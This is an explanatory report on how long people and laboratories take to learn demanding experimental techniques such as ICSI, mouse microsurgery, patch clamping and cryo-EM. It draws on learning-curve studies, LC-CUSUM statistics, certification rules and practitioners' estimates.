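# How long new laboratories take to master frontier experimental techniques

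## What counts as mastering a technique, and how is the time measured?

A laboratory that takes up a difficult experimental technique usually needs weeks, months or years before it can trust its results, because people have to learn the work through hands-on practice. This delay matters more as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over parts of the reading, planning and analysis in science. If those tasks speed up and the hands-on work does not, the time people need to learn that work may determine how fast research moves.

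Patch clamping records a cell's electrical activity through a glass pipette sealed to the cell's membrane. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) finds the structures of molecules by imaging flash-frozen samples with electrons. Reprogramming turns adult cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), which can become almost any cell type. Organoid culture grows stem cells into small three-dimensional tissues that resemble part of an organ.

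Written protocols exist for all four, but they leave out some of what practitioners know, partly because the people who write them do not notice that they know it. This unwritten know-how is usually called tacit knowledge. Asai, Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking reveals expert gaze patterns during intracytoplasmic sperm injection*, quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell", and their experiment is a good small example. In this technique, ICSI for short, an operator injects a single sperm into an egg. Seven experienced operators and eight novices each made ten injections into pig eggs, with water in place of the sperm, while a camera tracked their eyes. Before piercing the egg, the operator rotates it until the polar body, a small cell attached to the egg, sits at twelve or six o'clock, so that the needle does not damage the egg's chromosomes.

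Experts and novices took about equally long to pierce the egg, but the experts rotated it faster. They kept their eyes on the polar body, while the novices' gaze wandered and often settled on the needle tip. The instruction "rotate the egg" is correct but leaves out where to look. Once someone has measured this kind of detail, it can be added to the instructions, but most tacit knowledge is never measured and passes between laboratories in other ways. AI also speeds up some parts of ICSI more than others. According to *On AI's role in training professionals in assisted reproductive technology*, image analysis has cut the search for sperm in surgical samples from hours to minutes, but the result of the injection still depends on the operator's technical skill.

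### Three endpoints

A learning period runs from a person's or a laboratory's first work on a technique to a stated endpoint. The figure means very little without the endpoint, because two people who remember the same student taking three weeks and a year to learn a technique could both be right if they have different endpoints in mind.

The earliest endpoint is first success, when the technique has worked once. Independent operation comes later, when the learner works without supervision, often after a formal test. Reliable performance, which is what people usually mean by mastery, is a steady success rate close to that of experienced users.

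Fertility clinics have formal tests of whether staff can work alone. *Evidence and consensus on technical aspects of embryo transfer* recommends that an embryologist make at least 50 supervised transfers and reach a pregnancy rate within two standard deviations of the clinic's average before working alone. Someone cleared to work alone may still take a long time to perform reliably. Verhaeghe, El Hachem and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, followed seven residents (doctors in specialist training) at a French hospital as they learned to collect eggs from patients' ovaries with an ultrasound-guided needle. Each resident first watched, then emptied one ovary while a senior physician emptied the other, and finally did the whole procedure with the senior physician standing by.

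One of the seven reached that last stage 47 days after starting to use the needle, then took another 130 days to pass a statistical test of steady performance. This resident's learning period is therefore 47 or 177 days, depending on which endpoint is used. Measuring to the first success would give a third figure, which must fall within the 47 days because no department lets a resident perform the whole procedure before they have succeeded at half of it.

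When a learner becomes reliable depends on what the assessor counts as success. *Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training* tracked one operator learning to find endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The operator became reliable at spotting ovarian cysts after 20 scans and at spotting nodules on the ligaments behind the womb after 44.

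Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Learning curve for full-endoscopic lumbar decompression via interlaminar approach*, used operating time to judge when a spine surgeon had become competent. The surgeon had four years of experience with other methods and was learning to operate through an endoscope. By the 51st operation, he was finishing within 80 minutes often enough to count as competent. There were three complications in the first 30 operations and three in the next 30, so the complication rate showed no learning period detectable among the 60 patients.

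### A person's learning period and a laboratory's

A laboratory can take much longer to master a technique than any of its members needed to learn it, because it also has to buy and install equipment, find materials that work, get permits if it uses animals, and train colleagues so that it can still use the technique if the one person who knows it leaves. But a laboratory that hires someone who already has the skill may get its first success as soon as the equipment is running.

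Two studies in mice show how much preparation one person's count of attempts can leave out. *The heterotopic heart transplantation in mice as a small animal model* (Westhofen, Jelinek and colleagues, 2019) describes how a group in Hamburg learned to transplant a second heart into a mouse's abdomen. The group had already done the operation in rats for several years. Before the count of operations on live mice began, its surgeon studied papers and videos, operated on rats, practised on 20 dead mice, and spent several days at a time visiting groups that were already doing the mouse operation successfully. The group found the visits extremely helpful, but said the rat work carried over only in part because a mouse is so much smaller.

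Chen, Neumann and colleagues learned to inject tumour cells into the wall of a mouse's bowel through a tiny endoscope (*Establishment of an Endoscopy-Guided Minimally Invasive Orthotopic Mouse Model of Colorectal Cancer*, 2020). They had to buy the endoscope, which costs more than the instruments for open surgery, and they took advice from two pioneers of the method. They then published a long checklist covering details such as the angle of the needle and why tap water spoils the view. A second laboratory that starts from that checklist should need less time than the first, even if its members are no more dexterous.

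Any figure for how long a laboratory took to master a technique should therefore state what the laboratory could already do at the start, as well as the endpoint. A figure of four months to establish mouse heart transplantation could be accurate for the Hamburg surgeon but badly misleading for a group that has never sewn two blood vessels together.

### Kinds of evidence

The best evidence on how long learning takes is an attempt-by-attempt learning curve, which plots performance against the number of attempts or practice time. Someone records every attempt, including failures, and scores it by a rule fixed beforehand. The reader can then choose an endpoint and see when the learner reached it.

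Certification requirements are the numbers of supervised attempts that a professional body or a facility demands before it lets someone work alone. They state their endpoint clearly, and people with experience of many trainees set them. But a requirement is a committee's decision about a safe minimum, and it may not rest on measurements. For egg collection, we can compare the requirement with measurements. *The Maribor consensus*, the report of an expert meeting on fertility treatment, gives a minimum of 30 supervised collections, and at least 50 more done independently before full qualification. The residents in France who passed the statistical test did so after emptying 46 to 82 ovaries, equivalent to 23 to 41 complete collections. The supervised minimum of 30 falls within this range, so some trainees would meet it before they were reliable, and others would stay under supervision slightly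 longer than they needed.

Dated case histories record when a laboratory began and when it first got results. They are valuable because they give real dates and cover the whole laboratory rather than one person. But they probably overrepresent laboratories that were fast or persistent, because a group that tried for a year and gave up seldom publishes an account of it.

Practitioners' estimates, such as "it takes about a year to get good at this", are the weakest kind, because they rest on memory and seldom come with an endpoint. For ICSI, Asai and colleagues write that acquiring the microinjection skills alone "often requires several years of training", but they give no endpoint for that estimate. *Individualized LC-CUSUM training in ICSI* (Durban, García and colleagues, 2016) measured five trainees who injected latex beads into eggs, and all five became proficient after somewhere between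 35 and 80 injections, which is far less than several years of work. The two figures may both be right, because Durban and colleagues counted an injection as successful if the egg had not burst within 24 hours, whereas a clinic cares about fertilised eggs and, in the end, pregnancies.

The evidence for frontier laboratory techniques is mostly of the last three kinds. Attempt-by-attempt curves come overwhelmingly from medicine, and mainly from surgery. *Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies* searched the clinical literature and found 272 articles that formally assessed a learning curve; 92% of the procedures were surgical. Hospitals have a strong reason to count attempts because a beginner's failure harms a patient, whereas a failure in a research laboratory wastes a sample and an afternoon, and usually nobody records it. The medical studies are still useful here because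 they show how to measure learning properly and how much learners can differ.

### The learning-curve cumulative sum test

A trainee who has succeeded in seven of the last ten attempts may be competent, or may normally succeed half the time and have been lucky. The learning-curve cumulative sum test (LC-CUSUM) is a rule for deciding when there is enough evidence of competence. It is adapted from a test used to monitor factory production, which assumes that the process is running properly and raises an alarm when it drifts. Biau and Porcher (2010), in *A method for monitoring a process*, reversed this for learners by assuming that performance is inadequate and giving a signal once the evidence against that assumption is strong enough.

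The assessor first picks an acceptable failure rate, $p_0$, and an unacceptable one, $p_1$. The trainee's score starts at zero and changes after every attempt:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t)$$

$$W_t = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1} \ \text{after a success}, \qquad W_t = \ln\frac{p_0}{p_1} \ \text{after a failure}$$

Here $S_t$ is the score after attempt $t$, and $W_t$ is the step for that attempt. Each step is the logarithm of how many times more likely the result would be from a competent person than from an incompetent one, so the steps can be added. When the score reaches a limit $h$, the assessor declares the trainee competent.

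If the acceptable failure rate is 30% and the unacceptable rate is 50%, a competent person succeeds 70% of the time and an incompetent one 50%. Each success therefore adds ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, to the trainee's score, and each failure subtracts 0.51, because ln(0.3/0.5) is −0.51. With an illustrative limit of 1.25, three straight successes bring the score to 1.01, and a fourth brings it to 1.35, so the trainee passes. If the fourth attempt fails instead, the score drops to 0.50 and the trainee needs three more successes, passing on the seventh attempt at the earliest.

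The score cannot fall below zero, so a trainee who fails the first ten attempts needs four straight successes to pass, the same as a newcomer. The floor makes sense because the score is meant to measure whether the trainee is competent now. Without it, a long run of early failures would take many successes to offset.

A limit of 1.25 would be much too generous in practice, because a person who succeeds only half the time, the unacceptable rate in the example, will get four successes in a row after 30 attempts on average. Assessors therefore choose the limit by simulation. Waldstein, Bouché and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning*, simulated 10,000 series of 120 attempts each and chose a limit of 1.63 for their own failure rates. Within 120 attempts, the test with that limit passes 94% of competent trainees and 10%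 of those who are not competent.

Waldstein and colleagues studied only two trainees, who were learning to choose the right size of artificial hip socket from an X-ray. When the standard was a senior surgeon's plan, a medical student with no experience passed after 94 attempts, and a resident who had planned about 200 such operations before passed after 66. When the standard was the socket the surgeon actually implanted, the resident needed 103 attempts and the student had not passed after 120. Waldstein and colleagues attributed the difference to feedback, because the trainees saw the surgeon's plan after each attempt but never saw the final X-ray. That may be right, but the implanted size is also harder to predict than the surgeon's plan, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

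*Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill* (Campbell, Hecker and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates the test most clearly. Six undergraduates who had never placed an intravenous catheter or seen it done each got the same individual lesson from a veterinary anaesthetist. Each then attempted 60 placements in a model of a dog's foreleg with artificial blood in its veins. The scorers gave no feedback during the session. A placement counted only if the student pierced the skin at the right angle, advanced into the vein, threaded the catheter off its needle, and saw blood flow.

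With an acceptable failure rate of 10% and an unacceptable one of 25%, three of the six students passed, after 26, 32 and 48 placements. The other three had not passed after all 60 placements. When Campbell and colleagues relaxed the rates to 25% and 50% and reran the test on the same data, five of the six passed, after 18 to 55 placements.

Part of any learning period that LC-CUSUM reports is time spent demonstrating competence the student already has. Studies often calculate the steps from a failure rate only slightly above the acceptable one, and Campbell and colleagues allowed a deviation of 5 percentage points. *HipSim*, a study of simulated hip surgery with the same acceptable failure rate (10%) and deviation, gives steps of +0.057 for a success and −0.405 for a failure, so one failure cancels seven successes. At those steps, a student who never failed would still need 17 placements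 to reach the limit of 0.95 in the catheter study.

The six students failed 143 times in 360 placements, with individual totals ranging from 10 to 41. Nearly all the failures (137) came at two of the four steps, and different students struggled with different steps. One failed 29 times at threading the catheter and 3 times at finding the vein, while another failed 4 times at threading and 17 times at finding the vein. An average learning curve for the group would hide both these differences and the spread in totals. Campbell and colleagues cite earlier work that also found a wide spread, with new anaesthesia residents needing from 9 to 88 attempts to learn to place a breathing tube.

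Averages also leave out learners who never pass. Verhaeghe and colleagues report that residents needed a mean of 62 ovaries to reach proficiency, but only four of the seven reached it. The other three had shorter or interrupted placements and left without passing. If all seven had stayed long enough to pass, the mean might well have been higher.

### From attempts to months

Counts of attempts travel well between laboratories. A laboratory planning its year wants a date, though, and the conversion depends on how often the learner gets to practise. The four residents who passed the test in France show how much that matters:

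| Resident | Days until doing whole procedures | Further days until passing the test | Total days | Ovaries emptied before passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 16 | 42 | 82 |
| 3 | 80 | 32 | 112 | 67 |
| 4 | 32 | 74 | 106 | 53 |
| 7 | 47 | 130 | 177 | 46 |

Ranking these four residents by calendar time would almost exactly reverse their order of aptitude. Resident 2 needed the most attempts but finished in the fewest days, emptying about two ovaries a day. Resident 7 needed the fewest attempts but took more than four times as long, averaging one ovary every four days in a department that closed for part of August and the last week of December. Verhaeghe and colleagues give a mean of 21 weeks, which is longer than these totals would suggest, probably because it includes the initial weeks of observation.

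The Hamburg heart transplants are closer to the situation in a research laboratory, where one person learns a technique and then keeps using it. A single surgeon did 286 live operations between December 2015 and July 2017, about 20 months. An operation counted as a success if the transplanted heart beat well and the mouse lived for at least 48 hours. The first success came after 20 live operations. By the 60th, the time per operation had fallen from 250 minutes to 45, and the success rate had reached 90% for the first time.

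Westhofen and colleagues do not date the individual operations, but 286 in 20 months is about 14 a month. At an even pace, the first success would have come at about six weeks and the 60th operation at about four months. They recommend two months of constant operating, with 50 to 60 operations, which is roughly twice the average pace. If the surgeon operated more often at the start than later on, the 60th operation came nearer to two months. Both estimates exclude the earlier work on rats, the visits and the practice on dead mice.

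The surgeon probably had not reached reliable performance by the 60th operation. Operating time had levelled off by then, but many mice were still dying. Of the 286 mice, 121 died within 48 hours. Even if all of the first 60 were among them, at least 61 of the remaining 226 also died, so the success rate after the supposed end of the learning period averaged at most 73%. Bleeding where the surgeon had joined the vessels became less common, but it still occurred in 25% of the later operations, down from 43% of the first 60. The study supports four months as the time to a fast and settled routine, but it gives no learning period for a steady 90% success rate, because the surgeon does not seem to have reached that rate.

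Chen and colleagues had an easier technique to learn. They grouped 116 mice in the order of treatment and recorded how many tries each injection took. They placed the cells correctly on the first try in 35% of the first 40 procedures and 64% of the later ones. They perforated the bowel in 6% of all the mice, but never after the 40th procedure, and from then on every mouse got a successful injection within the permitted four tries. The first 20 procedures took 15 minutes each on average and the later ones about 10, so the learning period of 40 procedures took about eight and a half hours of work. The Hamburg surgeon's 60 operations must have taken at least 45 hours.

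Two people shared those 40 procedures, a veterinarian who had never used an endoscope and a surgeon with more than five years of endoscopy on human patients. Chen and colleagues report one curve for both. Forty is a sound figure for how long this laboratory took. For a beginner working alone, it could be too low, since a practised endoscopist did some of the procedures, or too high, since neither person did all 40. The injection also had a great advantage for a learner, because the bowel lining visibly lifted when the needle was in the right layer, so the operator knew at once whether the attempt had worked. The heart surgeon had to wait up to two days to find out.

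## How long does it take to learn patch clamping?

Most accounts say that a beginner needs several months to learn patch clamping, but nobody seems to have measured it properly. The most specific figure is about four months, for an engineer who learned to record from neurons in living mice. That is a long time, given that the operator knows within minutes whether an attempt has worked. One reason is that each attempt has several steps, and when one fails, a beginner often can't tell why.

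### Making a recording

In whole-cell recording, the usual form of the technique, the operator also breaks the patch of membrane under the sealed tip to connect the pipette to the inside of the cell.

Patch clamping begins with preparing the cells or tissue. Some laboratories use cells cultured on a glass slip. Others use brain slices, which means removing an animal's brain quickly, cutting it into slices about 0.3 mm thick and keeping them alive in oxygenated fluid. Recording in a living animal requires surgery. *Multiple Two-Photon Targeted Whole-Cell Patch-Clamp Recordings* (Jouhanneau and Poulet, 2019) describes drilling into a mouse's skull until the blood vessels show through the last 0.05 mm of bone, then picking that layer away with a needle. If the needle damages the brain's surface, the brain swells.

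At this stage the learner has to judge whether the cells are healthy. Slow dissection kills cells, and *Preparation of Acute Mouse Hippocampal Brain Sections for Transport* recommends building speed by practising on older mice, whose thicker skulls are harder to open. Beginners may not recognise the damage. Mariano Casado, a researcher quoted in Scientifica's *14 sharp tips for patch clamping*, has "seen students struggling for hours trying to patch dead cells". Rodriguez, who learned to patch brain slices without having taken a neuroscience class, had trouble even finding the right brain region.

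Next, a machine heats a glass tube and pulls it into a tip about two thousandths of a millimetre wide. The learner checks the tip by its electrical resistance, which Jouhanneau and Poulet like to keep between 5 and 8 megaohms. Below that range, the pipette gives better access to the cell but seals less often. Above it, breaking into the cell becomes difficult. A dirty tip can have the right resistance but rarely seals, so the learner also has to look at the tip.

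The operator then steers the pipette towards a cell, keeping it under positive pressure so that fluid flows out and the tip stays clean. The operator can't feel the tip touch a cell, so they watch for contact on a screen, which shows the current produced by small voltage pulses from the amplifier. A pulse of 5 millivolts through a resistance of 5 megaohms, for example, produces a current of 1,000 picoamps. When the tip touches a cell, the resistance rises and the current shrinks. According to Jouhanneau and Poulet, good contact with a neuron makes the current shrink rapidly and waver, whereas an abrupt, steady drop usually means that the tip has hit a capillary.

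When the pipette touches the cell, the operator releases the pressure and sucks gently, usually by mouth through a tube. If this works, the membrane seals to the glass and the resistance rises above a gigaohm (1,000 megaohms), forming what practitioners call a gigaseal. At a gigaohm, the same 5-millivolt pulse produces only 5 picoamps, so the trace goes almost flat. Molleman writes in *Ten Steps to Better Patch Clamping* that "the real art" of the technique lies in forming this seal. Ilya Kolb, an engineer who has worked on automating patch clamping, told Physics World that this delicate step is why biologists widely consider it an "artisanal skill".

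To build the robot described in *PatcherBot* (2019), Kolb, Landry and colleagues had to define the skill numerically. With cultured cells, the robot increases suction if the resistance is rising by less than 2.5 megaohms a second and reduces it if the resistance is rising by more than 40. A person makes the same adjustment by feel while watching the trace.

When a seal fails, the resistance stalls below a gigaohm. Jouhanneau and Poulet list five possible reasons, including dirt on the tip, too much pressure during the approach and the wrong concentration of the solution in the pipette. Scientifica, which makes patch-clamp equipment, says that three or four failed seals in a row probably mean the conditions need improving. An experienced person can act on that advice because they trust their own technique, but a beginner has to consider that their technique may be at fault.

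Breaking in takes another brief suck, which must rupture the patch without destroying the seal around it. The resistance then drops, and Kolb and colleagues count a break-in as successful if the resistance is below 800 megaohms and little current leaks through. Sometimes a pipette has sealed onto a bundle of nerve fibres and will never break in. *Challenges and Insights in Patch-Clamp Studies* notes that in brain slices with very small cells, it can be hard to tell whether the membrane has ruptured. *Functional dissection of synaptic circuits*, a review of recording in living animals, reports that one group had more success with slowly increasing suction than with a sudden pull, but that the step still depends heavily on the operator's experience.

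The operator can still lose the cell after all this, because a living animal's brain moves with every breath and heartbeat, and the broken membrane can close again. Jouhanneau and Poulet's recordings lasted 15 minutes on average, and the longest lasted 32 minutes.

Sean Brennan, an electrophysiologist interviewed in Hello Bio's *Electrophysiology Essentials*, says that people can blame their cells when the real problem is that the vibration-damping table isn't floating or the temperature control is off. A learner may therefore need days to work out why an attempt failed, even though the failure itself is quickly apparent.

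### Four months, and other figures

The estimate of several months dates back at least to May 2012, when MIT News covered a robot for patching neurons in living mice and reported that the manual skill "usually takes a graduate student or postdoc several months to learn". Suhasa Kodandaramaiah, the robot's lead developer, had spent about four months learning it and said he "got reasonably good at it".

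Kodandaramaiah started with no relevant background. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Robotics For In Vivo Whole Cell Patch Clamping* (2013), he describes "a particularly steep learning curve" for someone from mechanical engineering. One colleague at MIT taught him to set up the equipment and remove electrical noise, then supervised him until he was good at surgery on animals. Two others taught him the basics of patching outside the living animal.

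It is unclear whether the four months include all of that. MIT News says only that he spent them learning manual patch clamping, while Alzforum's *Research Brief* says he spent them learning to patch in living mouse brains. If Alzforum is right, the earlier training may have taken additional time. Either way, the figure comes from one person in a laboratory that already had the equipment and the teachers. A laboratory starting from nothing would probably need longer.

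"Reasonably good" is also a vague endpoint. The best available guess at the level Kodandaramaiah had reached is a success rate of around three in ten, which is respectable in living animals. This estimate comes from the team's tests of its robot, which included 59 fully manual attempts in living mice. Of these, 17 (29%) gave a whole-cell recording. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 41%, and Kodandaramaiah may not have made all of them himself.

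Other estimates range from weeks to years. *An Interactive Patch Clamping Simulation to Teach and Train Electrophysiology* (VandeLoo, Malta and colleagues, 2025) says proficiency often takes "weeks to months of dedicated, supervised practice". The Scientist (2012) and the Precision Biosystems Lab's *Cleaning Patch Pipettes Enables Fully Automated Neuroscience* both say months. *Q&A*, an article about combining patch clamping with gene sequencing, says the skill "can take years to master".

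These estimates may all be right for different levels of skill. A few weeks could be enough for a first success in cultured cells. *Q&A* reports that its laboratory collects 30 to 40 samples a day with two or three people working together on one set-up, and that the main limit on output is the skill and speed of the person patching. Reaching that speed might well take years.

The sources' agreement on "months" is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. The Scientist and MIT News were writing about the same robot. Craig Forest supervised Kodandaramaiah's thesis, directs the Precision Biosystems Lab, and is an author of both the simulation study and *PatcherBot*. Forest and his colleagues know the technique well, but they also build machines and software meant to spare people the training, which gives them a reason to stress how hard it is. Annecchino and Schultz, who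 work in a different group, also describe a steep learning curve that calls for "substantial training and innate skill" in *Progress in automating patch clamp cellular physiology* (2018). They don't estimate how long learning takes, and they also build patch-clamp robots.

None of the figures includes people who gave up. The Scientist reported in 2012 that only around 30 laboratories in the world did whole-cell recording in living animals, and Wagstaff (2012), in *Robot That Connects to Neurons Could Provide Key to Understanding*, estimated that about 30 people did. If several months of practice were enough for anyone to learn the technique, we might expect more people to use it. Many neuroscientists presumably had no need for it, but some must have tried it and stopped. Including them would make the typical learning period longer.

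Accounts by people who are still learning could help fill this gap, but they are rare and don't always give dates. Dorrego-Rivas had a PhD in the cell biology of neurons and had joined an expert laboratory as a postdoc when she wrote *Learning patch clamp electrophysiology from scratch*. She was still on "the very first steps", but she doesn't say how long she had been practising. She advises beginners to go home when sealing and breaking in keep failing after they have tried every remedy.

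### The level a learner is aiming at

According to Kolb and colleagues, an experienced user records roughly ten cells a day, and about 30% to 90% of their attempts succeed. A learner who fails on two out of three attempts could therefore be as good as some experts. Much of the variation in success rate comes from the tissue rather than the operator.

The clearest evidence comes from a robot, because its technique stays much the same from one preparation to the next. In *Cleaning patch-clamp pipettes for immediate reuse*, an early version of Kolb's machine recorded successfully in 6 of 10 attempts on cultured cells but only 10 of 34 in living mice. The difference arose before the break-in. The robot formed a gigaseal in 9 of the 10 attempts in culture and 13 of the 34 in mice, then lost three cells in each preparation while breaking in. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the result fits Annecchino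 and Schultz's account of living brains, where tips clog more often, the tissue pulsates, and the operator usually cannot see the cells and takes the first one the pipette meets.

Brain slices fall in between. According to *Patch-walking, a coordinated multi-pipette patch clamp for efficiently finding synaptic connections*, people patching slices under a microscope succeed in 30% to 80% of attempts. *High-throughput microcircuit analysis of individual human brains through next-generation multineuron patch-clamp* notes that even within slices, the rate varies greatly with tissue health, species, brain region and cell type.

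*Functional dissection of synaptic circuits* cites a group that succeeded in close to 20% of penetrations in living animals under optimal conditions. *In vivo whole-cell recording with high success rate* reports much higher rates, about 50% in anaesthetised rats and 70% to 80% with a variant in which a chemical makes small holes in the membrane so that the operator doesn't have to rupture it.

Jouhanneau and Poulet did better still with the ordinary method. A trained researcher inserted three pipettes at once into the brains of anaesthetised mice, 37 times in all. All three pipettes gave a recording in 17 of the trials, two did in another 17, one did in 2, and none did in the last. In total, 87 of the 111 pipettes gave a recording, or 78%. The researcher had several advantages over someone working blind. A two-photon microscope showed the cells as dark shadows against a fluorescent dye. Success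 rates fall with both age and depth, and these mice were only about three weeks old, with the cells less than 0.2 mm below the surface.

Two or more pipettes succeeded in 92% of trials, but in only 63% when the researcher also had to include at least one neuron of a particular labelled type. Trials that took longer also succeeded less often. Jouhanneau and Poulet conclude that working faster improves the success rate, although the longer trials may simply have involved more difficult preparations. If they are right, beginners fail more often because they are slow as well as because they make mistakes.

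The number of cells per day is an even less reliable guide to skill. Experienced people get two to four recordings a day in living animals, according to The Scientist. *Preparation of Acute Mouse Hippocampal Brain Sections for Transport* reports an average of 2.6 cells a day in slices, a quarter of Kolb's figure, but those slices had spent up to three hours in a sealed bottle. *Q&A* reports 30 to 40 samples a day, but only 10 to 15 when the laboratory also wants to see each cell's shape, because dye needs time to spread through the cell. Learners should compare their daily count with that of someone doing the same experiment.

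Low success rates also make it hard for learners to tell whether they are improving, because days without a recording are common by chance alone. Someone with a true success rate of 29% who makes five independent attempts a day will get no recordings on 18% of days, or nearly one working day a week. Blank days are probably more common than that, since a bad animal spoils a whole day's attempts.

### How much practice is four months?

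MIT News doesn't say how many attempts Kodandaramaiah made, but we can estimate the number roughly. Practising every working day for four months gives about 85 days of practice. An experienced person who gets three recordings a day in living mice, with a 29% success rate, makes about ten attempts a day. A learner who averages half as many would make about 425 attempts in four months.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If the learner spends the first month entirely on equipment and surgery, it drops to about 320 attempts. At an expert's pace throughout, it would be 850. For brain slices, a learner working at half the pace of someone who records ten cells a day with a 60% success rate would make about 700 attempts. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has counted the actual attempts. They suggest that learning to patch takes hundreds of attempts, whereas the Hamburg surgeon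 had settled into a routine with mouse heart transplants after 60 operations.

A two-week course can provide only a small part of that practice. The best-documented example is the Cell Physiology Workshop, which ran in Plymouth from 1984 to 2023 and then moved to Liverpool. According to Hello Bio, a reagent supplier, it is mainly for early-career researchers who have already done some electrophysiology. They attend lectures and choose two-day practical sessions, one of which covers whole-cell recording from pulling the pipette to analysing the data. At an expert's pace, two days would allow perhaps 35 attempts. Hello Bio says the sessions offer "plenty of opportunity" to master the techniques, but Brennan, who describes the course in the same article, warns that electrophysiology "will take time to master". The article gives no success rates for students before or after the course, so how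 much the course shortens the learning period is unknown.

The only attempt-by-attempt data come from a computer simulation. VandeLoo and colleagues asked five novices and five experts, each with at least a year of patching experience, to break into five simulated cells as fast as they could. The novices took 3.1 minutes on the first cell and the experts took 1.6, but both groups took 0.9 minutes on the fifth. Ten students who used the program at home improved from 6.0 minutes to 1.8, and 76 of their 136 attempts succeeded.

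The novices caught up with the experts after about ten minutes of practice. Since nobody learns to patch real cells in ten minutes, the simulation must leave out most of what makes the technique hard. Its users move the pipette with a keyboard and break in with an automatic pressure program. The simulated cells don't die on their own and are all equally easy to patch, and their seals never deteriorate. The novices quickly learned the order of the steps and the meaning of the traces on the screen, which suggests that these account for little of the months people spend learning.

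VandeLoo and colleagues note that there is no systematic literature on learning curves in patch clamping. They plan to train beginners on real equipment with and without the simulation. If they record every attempt, the study could provide the first proper learning curve for the technique.

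## How long does it take to adopt cryo-electron microscopy?

A beginner can learn to run a modern cryo-electron microscope in a few weeks of regular practice. A laboratory that wants the structure of its own protein may need far longer. The best-documented newcomer took roughly two to four years, and spent much of that time on the protein rather than the microscope. Unlike patch clamping, which depends on one person's skill at one set-up, cryo-EM can be divided into steps for different people, and increasingly software, to carry out, so no one person has to learn all of it.

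### From protein to atomic model

The usual way to solve a protein's structure with cryo-EM is single-particle analysis. The microscope photographs a huge number of copies of the protein, frozen at different angles in a thin layer of ice, and software combines the pictures into a three-dimensional map. The method needs so many copies because electrons damage proteins, so each exposure has to be weak, which leaves every picture very noisy.

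The work begins with biochemistry. Researchers get cells, often bacteria, to produce the protein and then separate it from everything else in them. They usually check the purified protein by negative staining, in which a dense metal salt surrounds the protein so that its outline shows up in a cheaper microscope at room temperature.

To freeze the sample, the user puts a drop on a grid, a small disc covered with a perforated film. A machine blots away most of the liquid and plunges the grid into liquid ethane, which cools the water so fast that it turns to glass instead of forming crystals. The user has to find the right blotting time, blotting force, temperature, humidity and type of grid for each protein, mostly by trial and error. In *Practices for running a research-oriented shared cryo-EM facility*, Walsh, Mayer and colleagues (2022) call this step the field's current bottleneck, because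 the thickness of the ice and the spread of the particles are hard to control or put into a protocol. The grid is then clipped into a holder. At the Harvard facility that Walsh and colleagues run, staff inspect every clipped grid before loading it, since a bad one can jam the microscope.

The user then screens the frozen grids by looking at them under the microscope. If the ice is too thick, or the particles clump together or all lie the same way up, the user goes back to freezing or even to purification. When a grid is good, the microscope collects thousands of images automatically. The best microscope at the Van Andel Institute in Michigan takes about 400 images an hour, or 18,000 in a two-day session (Meng, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2023, *Best practice*).

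Software then corrects the images for movement and blur, picks out everything that might be a particle, groups similar picks and averages each group. The user throws out the groups that look like junk, and the software builds a map from the rest. Most of the picks are junk. In one data set that Zafar, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking Barriers*, the software picked about 10.1 million candidates from 14,568 images, and 261,106 of them, fewer than 3%, ended up in the final map.

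A map's sharpness, or resolution, is measured in ångströms (Å), or tenths of a nanometre, and smaller numbers mean a sharper map. *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope* (Pathirage, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compares several maps of a coronavirus spike protein. At 4.55 Å, the protein's helices looked like plain tubes. At 4.06 Å and 3.86 Å, the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another were clearly visible, and the team could build an atomic model, which means fitting a known or predicted structure into the map, correcting it and checking it for impossible shapes.

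The division of labour in the table comes from the accounts by Zafar and colleagues, Pathirage and colleagues and Walsh and colleagues.

| Step | What people do | What machines and software do |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | Choose the cells and conditions, do most of the bench work, judge purity | Run the separation columns |
| Freezing | Prepare and handle grids, choose the settings | Blot and plunge |
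| Screening | Judge the ice and the particles | Take overview images, mark promising areas |
| Data collection | Choose magnification, dose and range of focus | Align the beam (on some microscopes), find targets, focus, take images overnight |
| Image processing | Decide which groups of particles to keep | Correct images, pick and sort particles, build the map |
| Atomic model | Choose a starting structure, correct it by hand | Predict a starting structure, refine the fit, flag errors |

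Automation has advanced most in the steps between grid preparation and the interpretation of results. At Harvard, a program processes the images while the microscope is still collecting them and needs only a few settings from the user, so novices can start interpreting results before they understand every step. Newer programs also automate much of the screening. Purification and grid preparation still depend mostly on people.

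### Learning to run the microscope

The Van Andel Institute has the clearest entry requirement. New users without experience learn staining, microscope theory, operation and safety, then must complete 40 hours of hands-on practice on the entry-level microscope and pass a proficiency test before they can use it alone. Forty hours is one full working week, or ten weeks at half a day a week. Experienced users can go straight to the test.

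This is a certification requirement rather than a measurement, and it covers only the entry-level microscope. That microscope is for stained samples at room temperature, so someone who has just passed may never have frozen a grid. A second course, on a mid-range microscope, teaches freezing, loading and automated data collection, but Meng and colleagues give no number of hours for it. Only staff learn to run the institute's best microscope. Users may set up data collection on it, but staff align it and check its performance.

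Pathirage and colleagues report that a new user in a Duke University protein laboratory takes about one month of regular practice to become a "superuser", who can work alone with frozen samples and train others. The group installed a small microscope in its laboratory, and in September 2023 the manufacturer spent two days training six members, all of whom had already collected data on a larger microscope. Those six wrote the operating procedure and began teaching their colleagues. By December 2025, the group had 14 fully trained users.

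The month is the group's own estimate. Pathirage and colleagues describe no formal test and give no records for individual learners. Conditions were also close to ideal for a beginner, with the microscope next door, experienced colleagues and proteins the laboratory already knew how to make. Thermo Fisher, which makes the microscope, employs some of the paper's authors. The paper also makes a much bigger claim, on thinner evidence, that every researcher can expect to become proficient in the whole process, from sample preparation to data analysis, within a month of mentored training.

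The Duke beginners probably also learned faster because they had less to learn. Software aligns the beam on their microscope each day with little human help. At Harvard, staff align the larger microscopes every day and teach experienced users the procedure only gradually. Walsh and colleagues don't expect newcomers to master it in a few short sessions spread over several weeks.

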